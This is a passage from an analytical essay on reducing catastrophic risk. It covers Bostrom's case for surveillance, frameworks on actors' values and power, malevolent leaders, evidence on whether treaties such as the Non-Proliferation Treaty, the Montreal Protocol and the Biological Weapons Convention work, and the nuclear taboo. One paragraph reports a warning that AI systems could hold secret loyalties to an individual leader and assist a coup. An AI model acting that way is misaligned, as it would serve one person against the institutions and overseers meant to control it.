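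Permanent tyranny of this sort would be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would lose most of its potential. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is lower, so surveillance could reduce the risk of devastation yet increase existential risk. Suppose surveillance cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but brought a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If every devastation were an existential catastrophe, existential risk would fall from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. If only one devastation in ten were, existential risk would rise from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. The case for surveillance depends heavily on how often humanity would recover from the disasters that surveillance prevented.

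Bostrom replies that he is weighing one consideration, not giving a verdict. He argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of these measures because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak.

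Bostrom also argues that a well-designed system might reduce the risk of tyranny. Its designers could require several independent parties to approve each use, and could limit what each official could see. If nobody built such a system while things were calm, a frightened government might build a much worse one in a crisis. Bostrom expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. His argument is plausible, but it depends on the designers keeping control of the system, and he admits that a well-intentioned project might go wrong or inspire others to build systems without the same safeguards.

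In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to leaving out the disadvantages of stronger government. If Bostrom looks for its new benefits in unusual futures, Hanson argues, somebody should look just as hard for new dangers there. He also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, because he has never seen a data series that shows it. He quotes a 2018 comment by Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. This lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt that the threat is growing steadily, but a weaker reason to rule out a black ball, which could arrive suddenly.

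Ćirković worries that surveillance would create more of the people it was supposed to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth, years after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. If creeping totalitarianism radicalised people like this, governments might respond with more surveillance and radicalise still more of them. The mechanism is believable, but a novel is not evidence of how common it is. Bostrom's arithmetic implies that doubling the number of destroyers would add only 5 to 10 percentage points to the risk, while multiplying it by ten would add 17 to 33. So the effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of a system that stopped nearly everyone.

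Other writers have looked for less drastic arrangements. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the EA Forum, rejects worldwide real-time surveillance as things stand, partly because of the risk of permanent totalitarianism. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. An expiry date would help only if those in charge obeyed it, so somebody else would need enough power to enforce it. Nobody has worked out how little power would be enough, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still lists as open questions how to avoid authoritarianism and how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable.

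Bostrom recommends starting with modest measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and equipment, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers, and protecting whistleblowers. These guard against fewer dangers than a panopticon would, but they would also be much less useful to a future tyrant.

### Benevolence, intelligence and power

Whether surveillance makes the world safer depends largely on who controls it. In *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*, Aird and Justin Shovelain (2020) propose judging actions in general by how they would change an actor's benevolence, intelligence or power, and by what the actor is like already. An actor can be a person, a group, an institution or humanity as a whole.

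Benevolence, intelligence and power have special senses in this framework. Benevolence is how well an actor's moral values fit the goal of improving the long-term future, so someone who cares about future generations has more of it than someone who cares only about people alive today. Intelligence includes knowledge, foresight and any other mental ability or accurate belief that helps the actor make and carry out plans. Power covers everything else that helps, such as money, political office, charm and physical force.

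Aird and Shovelain imagine a group on an island with a lush forest and a pit of lava. A benevolent leader wants to take everyone to the forest, an intelligent leader knows where it is and how to get there, and a powerful leader can persuade the others to come and has enough food for the journey. If a benevolent leader mistakes the lava for the forest, better information may save the group, but more food and a greater ability to persuade people will get everyone to the lava sooner.

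This is why they consider benevolence the safest of the three to increase, followed by intelligence and then power. Better values will very rarely make an actor more harmful. More intelligence can help a well-meaning actor notice a mistake, but it also makes a malicious one more effective. More power doesn't correct mistakes, so it can be harmful in the hands of someone malicious or badly misinformed.

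Aird and Shovelain therefore propose that more intelligence is beneficial only above some threshold of benevolence, and more power only above some threshold of benevolence and intelligence combined. They can't say exactly where the thresholds are, and think they vary with the kind of help. It might be safe to teach a merely selfish dictatorship about the world's most important problems, but not about biotechnology. Helping a politician win office could be good if the politician cares about all countries and generations and understands the risks of new technology, but bad if the politician cares just as much and believes that helping future generations means speeding up all technology.

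That politician also shows a weakness in the claim about benevolence, because someone who didn't care about the future might never have bothered to speed anything up. Giving such a person better values without better information could make things worse, which may be why Aird and Shovelain say "very rarely" and not "never". People can also mistake moral fervour for benevolence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including those under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Fanatics are certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means. They aren't benevolent in Aird and Shovelain's sense, because they don't care about everyone, but many of them would say they were building a better world. A campaign to make people more idealistic could strengthen either benevolence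 or fanaticism.

Institutions fit the framework less neatly than individuals do. A company's main goals may not be the main goals of any of its directors or employees. An official with ordinary values may behave well because of rules and incentives. This matters for differential progress because rules are often easier to change than a person's character. Some rules also make power safer to grant. Elections, for instance, give the winner power but let voters take it away.

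### Malevolent leaders

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann examine what happens when a malevolent person gains great power. By malevolence they mean very high levels of at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others without regard for morality), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler had men who had plotted to kill him filmed as they died in agony.

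Malevolent people may be unusually common among leaders, because their traits often come with an obsession with power and may help them gain it. Althaus and Baumann argue that such leaders could make great-power war more likely, take reckless gambles in a crisis and weaken the institutions that might restrain them. The worst outcome would be a malevolent dictator who gained control of the whole world and used advanced technology to keep it permanently.

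The evidence for much of this is thin, and Althaus and Baumann say they are only somewhat confident in the links between malevolent leaders and these wider risks. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good. Extremist ideology or political instability may also explain the atrocities better than personality. As evidence that personality matters, they cite Gallagher and Allen, who found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. They also point out that some rulers with almost unchecked power, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, used it relatively well. A leader's character therefore probably matters most where institutions do least to restrain it.

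Institutions could reduce risk by keeping malevolent people out of powerful positions. Existing tests for malevolence rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, in which an intelligent candidate can lie. Psychologists have also learned much of what they know about psychopaths from prisoners, but the most dangerous people may have enough self-control to stay out of prison. Althaus and Baumann therefore want research into tests that are hard to cheat, perhaps using brain imaging or reports from former colleagues.

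Even a good test would make many mistakes. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 candidates for high office are highly malevolent, and a test catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 18 people correctly and 49 wrongly, so almost three-quarters of those flagged would not be highly malevolent. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could also misuse the tests by falsely branding their opponents as psychopaths. A ruler who controlled the testing could use it in this way to stay in power.

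Political institutions can protect against malevolent leaders without requiring anyone to diagnose a candidate. Althaus and Baumann suspect that people have already found many of the best methods, including the separation of powers and democracy itself. They also suggest rewarding cooperation between parties, since bitter political contests may favour ruthless people. Choosing leaders by lottery would, on average, select malevolent people at the rate they occur in the population. That could be an improvement if competition for office currently favours them, but it would also remove any screening by voters.

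These protections work partly because a ruler needs other people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. Advanced AI could weaken that restraint. *How to make the future better* draws on an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who warn that AI systems could be loyal to an individual leader instead of an institution, or have secret loyalties. The proposed safeguards include requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and restricting access to the systems, even for senior executives.

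## Have treaties reduced catastrophic risk, or has technology done the work?

Governments have made more than 250,000 international treaties, and they keep most of their promises. This compliance does not by itself support Bostrom's hope that stronger global institutions could make the world safer, because a government may promise only what it was going to do anyway. Switzerland, for example, has no coast and could keep a treaty against aircraft carriers without changing its behavior.

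Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, raised this problem against scholars they called the managerial school. Those scholars had observed that states usually comply with treaties, that punishment plays little part in this, and that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change. They concluded that advice, money and openness would do more for cooperation than sanctions. Downs and colleagues replied with a story about a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She doesn't consider that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

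A treaty's "depth" is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues show why deeper treaties are harder to keep. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to equal cuts. Both gain from the deal, but each could gain more for a while by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country suspends the deal. The threat of a suspension lasting two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of a permanent suspension can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

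This reasoning assumes that the victim of cheating can retaliate, which is reasonable for tariffs. But if a state secretly builds a decisive weapon, other states may be unable to retaliate. Arms treaties therefore need a way to catch cheating early as well as a way to punish it.

### What 224 studies found

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to go beyond counts of compliance by collecting every quantitative study of treaties' effects, and published their synthesis in *PNAS* in 2022. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

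In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. To compare studies of outcomes as different as child labour, trade and pollution, they converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). The treaty with the most harmful associations was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, after which child labour rose. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

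They also compared treaty designs. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results, not procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries seemed to do better, perhaps because negotiators weaken the terms to satisfy more countries. Effects were also larger when measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, so Poirier thinks the attention and contacts surrounding negotiations may matter more than the resulting law.

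The enforcement result supports Downs and colleagues against the managerial school. It may also help explain why trade treaties worked with or without formal penalties, since a country can always respond to a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs.

For catastrophic risk, though, the averages are a poor guide. A z-statistic depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data behind it. If a treaty cuts some harm by 10 per cent and the standard error is 10 points, z is 1 and the result looks like noise. If more data brings the standard error down to 2 points, the same cut gives a z of 5. Trade produces figures every year for almost every country, while nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Trade treaties would therefore have an advantage in this comparison even if security treaties were just as effective.

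The synthesis also covered only treaties between more than two countries, so it left out the agreements by which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. The last of these, New START, expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, 2026).

Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the considerable effort. That is sensible advice about an average treaty, but it may be wrong about one meant to prevent a very large, unlikely disaster. Suppose a treaty costs $100 million to negotiate and has a 1 per cent chance of working. If it works, it lowers the probability of a war that would kill 100 million people by one in a thousand. On average it saves 1,000 lives at $100,000 each, which is cheap by the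 standards rich countries apply to road safety. Yet 99 out of 100 such treaties would fail, and the data would not show the benefit of the one that worked.

### Who would have built the bomb anyway?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It lets five members keep their nuclear weapons but requires them to pursue negotiations towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

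Countries may have complied with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because it asked them to do little that they wouldn't have done anyway. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* divides the countries that joined into three types. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others did, but joined reluctantly under pressure from allies or to gain access to technology, and then came under inspection. In the third type, new leaders regretted their predecessors' promise but could not withdraw without revealing their plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third types, and researchers can't tell which countries belong to each type because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to pretend that it doesn't.

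Comparing treaty members with non-members can make a treaty look effective even when it has changed nothing. Suppose that 20 of 100 hypothetical countries want a nuclear weapon, and that half of those 20 pursue one whether or not they join the treaty. If 76 of the uninterested countries join but only 4 of the interested ones do, 2 of the 80 members will pursue a weapon (2.5 per cent), compared with 8 of the 20 non-members (40 per cent). The rate is sixteen times higher among non-members only because most of the countries that wanted a weapon did not join.

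Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's observable circumstances to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, the estimated probability that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies, 6 had found less proliferation among members, and 7 had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

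Matching can't remove differences that nobody observes, such as a secret wish for nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests imply that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS still doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, partly because so few countries have built nuclear weapons that reclassifying one or two can change the findings. Comparing members with non-members could also understate the treaty's effect, because a country outside it may choose not to build nuclear weapons if its neighbours have joined.

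Jeffrey Kaplow has since tested the treaty's effect with several other statistical methods and with records of government deliberations, and he too concludes that it slowed proliferation. In *Signing Away the Bomb*, he argues that states are reluctant to give up nuclear weapons unless they expect others to do the same, and that signs that the system works persuade them to join. This complicates the division into three types. Two neighbours might each be happy without a bomb, yet each might build one for fear that the other would. If a treaty with inspectors reassures them both, it has prevented two nuclear programmes.

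American power deserves some of the credit. Reviewers in a roundtable for the International Security Studies Forum largely accepted the political scientist Nicholas Miller's case that American sanctions have helped to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Their effect is hard to see because leaders who expect sanctions may never start a weapons programme. Leaders who start one anyway care least about sanctions, so sanctions tend to look ineffective when they are imposed.

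Kaplow also finds that governments have punished violators inconsistently and that the treaty has fostered nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly from civilian technology. The treaty may therefore have reduced the number of countries with bombs while increasing the number that could build one quickly. Its members are also finding it harder to agree. Meyer (2026) reports that their review conference in April and May 2026 failed, as the previous two had.

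There are probably fewer nuclear-armed states than there would have been without the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and so fewer pairs of countries that could fight a nuclear war, but no one knows how many fewer. The treaty did much less to limit the American and Soviet arsenals, which held most of the world's warheads and could do the most damage.

### The ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is probably the most widely admired environmental treaty, and its history shows how a treaty and a technology can affect each other. The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safer replacement for poisonous or flammable refrigerants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, which would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. The likely results included more skin cancer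 and cataracts, and poorer harvests and fisheries.

Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* describes how the US Congress dealt with "nonessential" uses of CFCs, for which substitutes were already available, before the harder ones. In 1985 scientists showed that ozone over Antarctica was badly depleted. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 and 1992 they strengthened this to a complete ban and added more chemicals. Members of the agreement restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and threatened to ban products made with them. Within a decade, production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

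*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) uses patents and scientific articles to test whether the Montreal Protocol led to work on CFC substitutes, or whether governments agreed to it only because industry already had a substitute. It compares 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs with molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Before the treaty was signed in 1987, few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes, and the trend was flat. Afterwards, patents rose by 400 per cent and articles by 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. A second method, which weights the comparison molecules so that together they resemble the substitutes before the treaty, gave smaller increases of about 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles.

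Companies might have invented the substitutes before the treaty and kept them secret until they needed patents. Dugoua argues that patents would then have jumped just after the signing and fallen back, because each company would have wanted to file before its competitors. Instead, they rose gradually. She also considered whether worried consumers had driven the research, but patents rose about as much for molecules that were not used in consumer appliances. Opinion polls also suggest that ozone loss was not a leading public concern, since Americans ranked it fourteenth among 28 environmental problems around the time of the treaty, according to Pielke.

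Pielke nevertheless gives existing technology more of the credit. DuPont, then the largest producer of CFCs, identified a leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's commercial interests helped shape the treaty. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international regulation offered the company a market for newer chemicals that could earn more.

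These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Chemists had known the candidate molecules on paper for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic and adapt them to many kinds of equipment. DuPont had little reason to pay for this work while customers could keep buying cheap CFCs. Dugoua's figures are good evidence that regulation sped up the research, but weaker evidence that the treaty in particular did. American companies also feared that their own government would act alone, and the ozone hole was making that more likely.

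Each side can be right, as a simple example shows. Suppose a substitute costs a manufacturer $5 more per unit than CFCs, and a regulation adds $3 per unit to the cost of using CFCs. The manufacturer pays the $3 and keeps using CFCs. If research alone cuts the substitute's extra cost to $2, the manufacturer still has no reason to switch, because technology is enough on its own only when it makes the safer option cheaper than the dangerous one. With both the research and the regulation, switching saves $1 per unit.

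Dugoua disagrees with pessimists about shallow treaties. She accepts that the original protocol required little more than the industry thought feasible, but argues that companies invested in meeting it because it was binding. Their research lowered the cost of further cuts, so governments could later agree to a ban that would have been too expensive in 1987. On this account, a treaty can start shallow and become deep if it has some force from the start.

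Generalising from this one success is risky. DeSombre calls it "remarkably particular" in the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*. MIT Technology Review notes that the new compounds could replace CFCs more or less directly, whereas fossil fuels have no such easy substitute. Even within the protocol, governments had more trouble with methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone. American strawberry growers said they had no adequate replacement, and they won exemptions for about a decade after the 2005 deadline. The trade rules and institutions were the same as for CFCs, but the substitute was worse and the users fought harder.

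### A ban without inspectors

On paper, the Biological Weapons Convention was more ambitious than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids all members, including the great powers, from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. But it provided for no inspectors or automatic penalties. A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

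The convention required little change from the United States. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons. Complying would have required a large change from the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders broke the convention from the start. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that made civilian medicines as a cover for military work. At its height, the programme, including the army's own laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax agent in wartime.

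In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the site. Western governments only began to learn the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to full foreign inspection.

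The convention could have raised risk in several ways. Western governments that trusted it may have spent less on vaccines and detection. The need to hide violations gave Soviet officials another reason to lie about Sverdlovsk while doctors there were treating the victims. The absence of inspections may also have encouraged cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he emigrated to the United States in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, and they had no agreed way to prove to him that they weren't.

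Most of the Soviet expansion would probably have happened without the convention. The country had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and prominent Soviet biologists were urging its leaders to exploit the new genetics. Nixon had decided to give up American biological weapons three years before the convention, so the convention was not responsible for any vulnerability that created.

The convention may also have helped. It made biological weapons illegal, so once Pasechnik had talked, Britain and the United States could accuse the Soviet Union of breaking its word instead of just asking it to stop. *Our WMD treaties are working* argues more broadly that this convention and similar agreements have curbed the spread and use of the worst weapons. Very few countries have built biological arsenals since 1975, but most may never have wanted them, and the exceptions show that the convention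 could do little to stop a determined government. South Africa was a member when it ran a secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq had signed but not ratified the convention when it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin.

The convention's total effect depends heavily on the Soviet Union, because so much of the danger was there. Suppose the Soviet programme accounted for 10 units of risk and all other countries together for 2. If the convention halved the risk from the other countries, it removed 1 unit. But if it also made the Soviet programme 10 per cent more dangerous, by encouraging secrecy and Western complacency, it added 1 unit, cancelling the benefit. No one knows the real numbers. The most likely reading of the history is that the convention had little effect on risk while the Soviet Union lasted, and has lowered it slightly since by making such programmes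 harder to justify at home and abroad. The treaty's effect is difficult to separate from that of an older revulsion against germ warfare.

Inspections would have helped, but germ weapons programmes are harder to monitor than nuclear ones because they don't need specialised plants. The same fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories.

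### The case for technology

Treaties have a mixed record, and Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argues in *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination* that the problems externalities cause generally ease only when somebody invents a way to make the socially better choice cheap or privately profitable. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the person who causes it, as smoke falls on a factory's neighbours. Economists usually recommend addressing externalities with taxes, subsidies or bargaining.

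Tabarrok's main example is Pittsburgh, which burned so much coal that people called it the "smoky city". In 1941, after decades of campaigning, the city passed a law requiring households to use cleaner fuel or special burners. It delayed enforcement until 1947 because of the war, and made concessions to industry. Meanwhile, a pipeline brought natural gas, and annual gas sales rose from $67 million in 1938 to $140 million ten years later. Diesel locomotives also replaced coal-burning ones. Tabarrok adds that heavy smoke had been declining long before 1941, and he quotes the researchers Joel Tarr and Karen Clay, who credit the city's first period of clean air to gas "rather than public policy".

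He argues more generally that even a law that worked perfectly could only have achieved the least bad compromise, because with only coal available, Pittsburgh had to choose between dirty air and too little energy. Gas gave people both more energy and cleaner air.

The Pittsburgh evidence is less decisive than it looks. The sales figures are in dollars, and American consumer prices rose by about 70 per cent over those ten years, so the quantity of gas sold may not have doubled. The law could also have sped up the switch to gas. Households that had to buy treated coal or a special burner had more reason to pay for a gas connection, and the city began enforcing the law while gas was spreading. Tabarrok allows that the law may have contributed. His sequence of events shows that gas was necessary, but not that it would have spread as quickly without the law.

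Tabarrok makes a similar argument about infectious disease. Cities have used quarantine since medieval Venice held ships for forty days, but he thinks no such measure ever came close to matching vaccines. Without a vaccine, even perfect coordination would leave people to choose between frequent epidemics and living far apart. He is surely right that vaccines made the larger difference, but he is wrong that they have eradicated "many diseases". Smallpox is the only human disease eradicated so far. It survived for another 180 years after Edward Jenner demonstrated his vaccine in 1796, and disappeared after the World Health Organization ran a global campaign, which the Soviet Union had proposed and both superpowers supported during the Cold War. The campaign had a better vaccine and better needles than Jenner did, but it also needed governments to track down outbreaks in the poorest parts of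 the world.

Tabarrok offers leaded petrol as a counterexample to his own thesis. Catalytic converters need unleaded fuel, and car makers fitted them to meet government limits on exhaust emissions, not because drivers demanded them. He says electric cars might eventually have solved the problem, but political action saved people from decades of lead exposure.

One reader of *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination* reasonably asked what justified the word "most", since it would be just as easy to list problems that laws and social norms had solved. Tabarrok gives examples, and nobody in the discussion knew of a systematic count. A list of famous problems may also favour technology, because people notice a dramatic invention more readily than the ordinary laws and habits that let millions of strangers live together. The same reader pointed out that societies with identical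 technology differ widely in how well they work.

Other readers observed that coordination had produced some of the technologies. Tabarrok expects cheap solar power to do what carbon taxes have not, but solar panels became cheap after decades of public research and subsidies, which governments paid for largely because of environmental concerns. Another reader argued that replacing CFCs required both an alternative and a political decision to adopt it. Dugoua's patent data support this argument. Tabarrok also says that inventors receive only a small part of the value they create, so a society that leaves invention to the market will get too little of it.

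He acknowledges that technology also causes many of the problems it later solves. Cars rid Manhattan of horse manure but then polluted its air with lead. Fritz Haber's process for making ammonia replaced dwindling supplies of natural fertiliser, but also kept Germany supplied with explosives during the First World War. Midgley, who helped replace poisonous refrigerants with CFCs, had earlier discovered that lead made petrol burn more smoothly.

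His argument is also weaker for weapons than for pollution. Pittsburgh's factory owners wanted energy and were glad to get it without smoke. Someone who builds a biological weapon wants the harm itself, so a cleaner product can't replace it. Technology can still help by protecting the victims or exposing the builder, but it can't make the builder lose interest except by providing a different weapon, as nuclear bombs did for Nixon.

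### Institutions or technologies?

When a hazard is a side effect of something useful, funders should usually pay for research on a substitute first. One country or foundation can fund that research without anybody's permission, and a good substitute then spreads to countries that would never have signed a treaty. A binding rule is much more useful once a substitute is nearly competitive, because it can close the remaining gap and give companies a reason to finish developing the substitute at their own expense. That is roughly what happened with CFCs. If campaigners demand a strict treaty while the only alternative is ruinously expensive, they will probably get a weak treaty or none.

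Deliberate weapons call for a different balance between treaties and technology. Vaccines, protective equipment and early detection work whether or not a rival keeps its promises, and after the Soviet biological weapons programme it would be foolish to rely on promises alone. But defences are never complete, and Bostrom's warning about threats where attackers have a lasting advantage applies here. Institutions that stop people from building such weapons are therefore worth having even if they work only some of the time. The evidence on the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that institutions of this kind sometimes work.

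Comparing spending on treaties and technology can be misleading, since treaties are cheap. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit with a handful of staff, and the organisation that enforces the separate ban on chemical weapons employs about 500 people. Developing a single vaccine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Treaties mostly lack powerful governments that are willing to accept inspections and punish violators, and a donor can't simply buy that willingness. More money for conferences would do little to create it. Funding inspectors, or lawyers and scientists who work out how a penalty could operate, is more likely to help, because the evidence consistently favours enforcement over promises alone.

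Some of the most useful spending would go to methods of checking compliance, which Sandberg counts as safety technology. Better ways to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant without exposing commercial secrets would weaken the American objection of 2001 and make a serious inspection system easier to negotiate. Such methods would probably help the Biological Weapons Convention more than signing up the few countries that haven't joined.

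## Do social norms hold when the stakes are high?

No treaty binds the nine nuclear-armed countries to a general ban on using their weapons. A treaty with such a ban came into force in 2021, but none of them has joined it. Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even though several of the nine have fought long wars and lost some of them. If a social norm explains even part of this restraint, norms can lower a very large risk at little expense.

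Norms restrain people partly by penalizing violations. Suppose a nuclear strike would bring a country a military gain worth 10 units and a loss worth 4 from reduced trade and broken alliances. Its leader has a reason to strike. If other countries feel strongly enough about nuclear weapons to raise the loss to 12, that reason disappears. But it returns if the gain rises to 15, perhaps because the country is about to lose a war it badly needs to win. So a norm that works only through penalties is least likely to hold when a country has the most to gain by breaking it.

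Norms also affect what people expect of one another. A government that trusts its rival not to strike first has less to gain from striking first. Norms also affect which options people consider. If officers see nuclear weapons as fundamentally different from other weapons, they may never draw up a plan to use them for a president to reject, so nobody weighs the benefits against the harms. Scholars who write of a nuclear "taboo" mean this stronger effect. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* quotes a definition of a taboo as "a particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition".

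### Why has nobody used a nuclear weapon since 1945?

The usual explanation for why leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 is deterrence, the fear of retaliation. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls this explanation "either wrong or incomplete". She allows that luck played a part but argues that a moral prohibition did too. Her 2007 book of the same name studies four times American leaders considered using the bomb: against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991.

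Deterrence does not easily explain these cases, because North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and a defeat in Vietnam despite having thousands of warheads. Deterrence could explain some of this restraint, since the Soviet Union might have retaliated on behalf of an ally. But it is a poor explanation for the 1991 Gulf War, because Soviet leaders had supported the United Nations' demands on Iraq.

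The restraint also seems to have grown over time, as a norm would. American leaders in 1945 treated the bomb as a legitimate weapon. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, President Eisenhower later gave commanders permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they couldn't reach him. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained in 1953 that people were drawing a "false distinction" between atomic weapons and others, and he wanted to break it down. His complaint is good evidence that the norm existed, because he opposed it.

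Military prudence is the other main rival explanation for why nuclear weapons were not used. Leaders with no moral objection might have refused to use them on military grounds. In a secret 1967 report, four scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that small nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage in Vietnam, and would do it great harm if the enemy obtained some and used them in return. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. He wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging even one armoured division, dispersed in the desert, would have taken a considerable number of weapons.

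In a 2005 article on the origins of the nuclear taboo, Tannenwald describes how other schools of thought would explain the record. Realists, who expect states to follow their interests, would say that any tradition of restraint suits the most powerful states. Rationalists could accept that a taboo exists, but would say that people adopted it for the obvious reason that the weapons are uniquely destructive and nobody can defend against them. The norm would then depend on those facts about the weapons.

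Engineers can now make accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons that might destroy a bunker while killing far fewer people nearby than older bombs would. These weapons make nuclear use more likely if leaders have held back because nuclear weapons are clumsy and kill too many civilians, but not if they have held back because any nuclear explosion crosses a line. The historical cases can't settle which explanation is right, because moral and practical reasons mostly supported the same choice.

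The long record of non-use does not show that the restraint is reliable either. Ten countries have had nuclear weapons at some time since 1945, for a total of roughly 500 country-years. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance per year of using one in war, the chance of no use in all that time would be about 8 per cent, so the true rate is probably lower. But at 0.1 per cent, the chance of no use would be about 61 per cent, so the record would be unsurprising. At that rate, there would be a 59 per cent chance that at least one of nine nuclear-armed countries would use a nuclear weapon in war in the next hundred years.

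### What citizens will support

If ordinary people hold a taboo against nuclear weapons, they should reject them even when they would work better than conventional ones. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this by showing Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. The nuclear attack always had a 90 per cent chance of success, but the conventional attack's chance was 90, 70 or 45 per cent, depending on which version of the story a respondent read.

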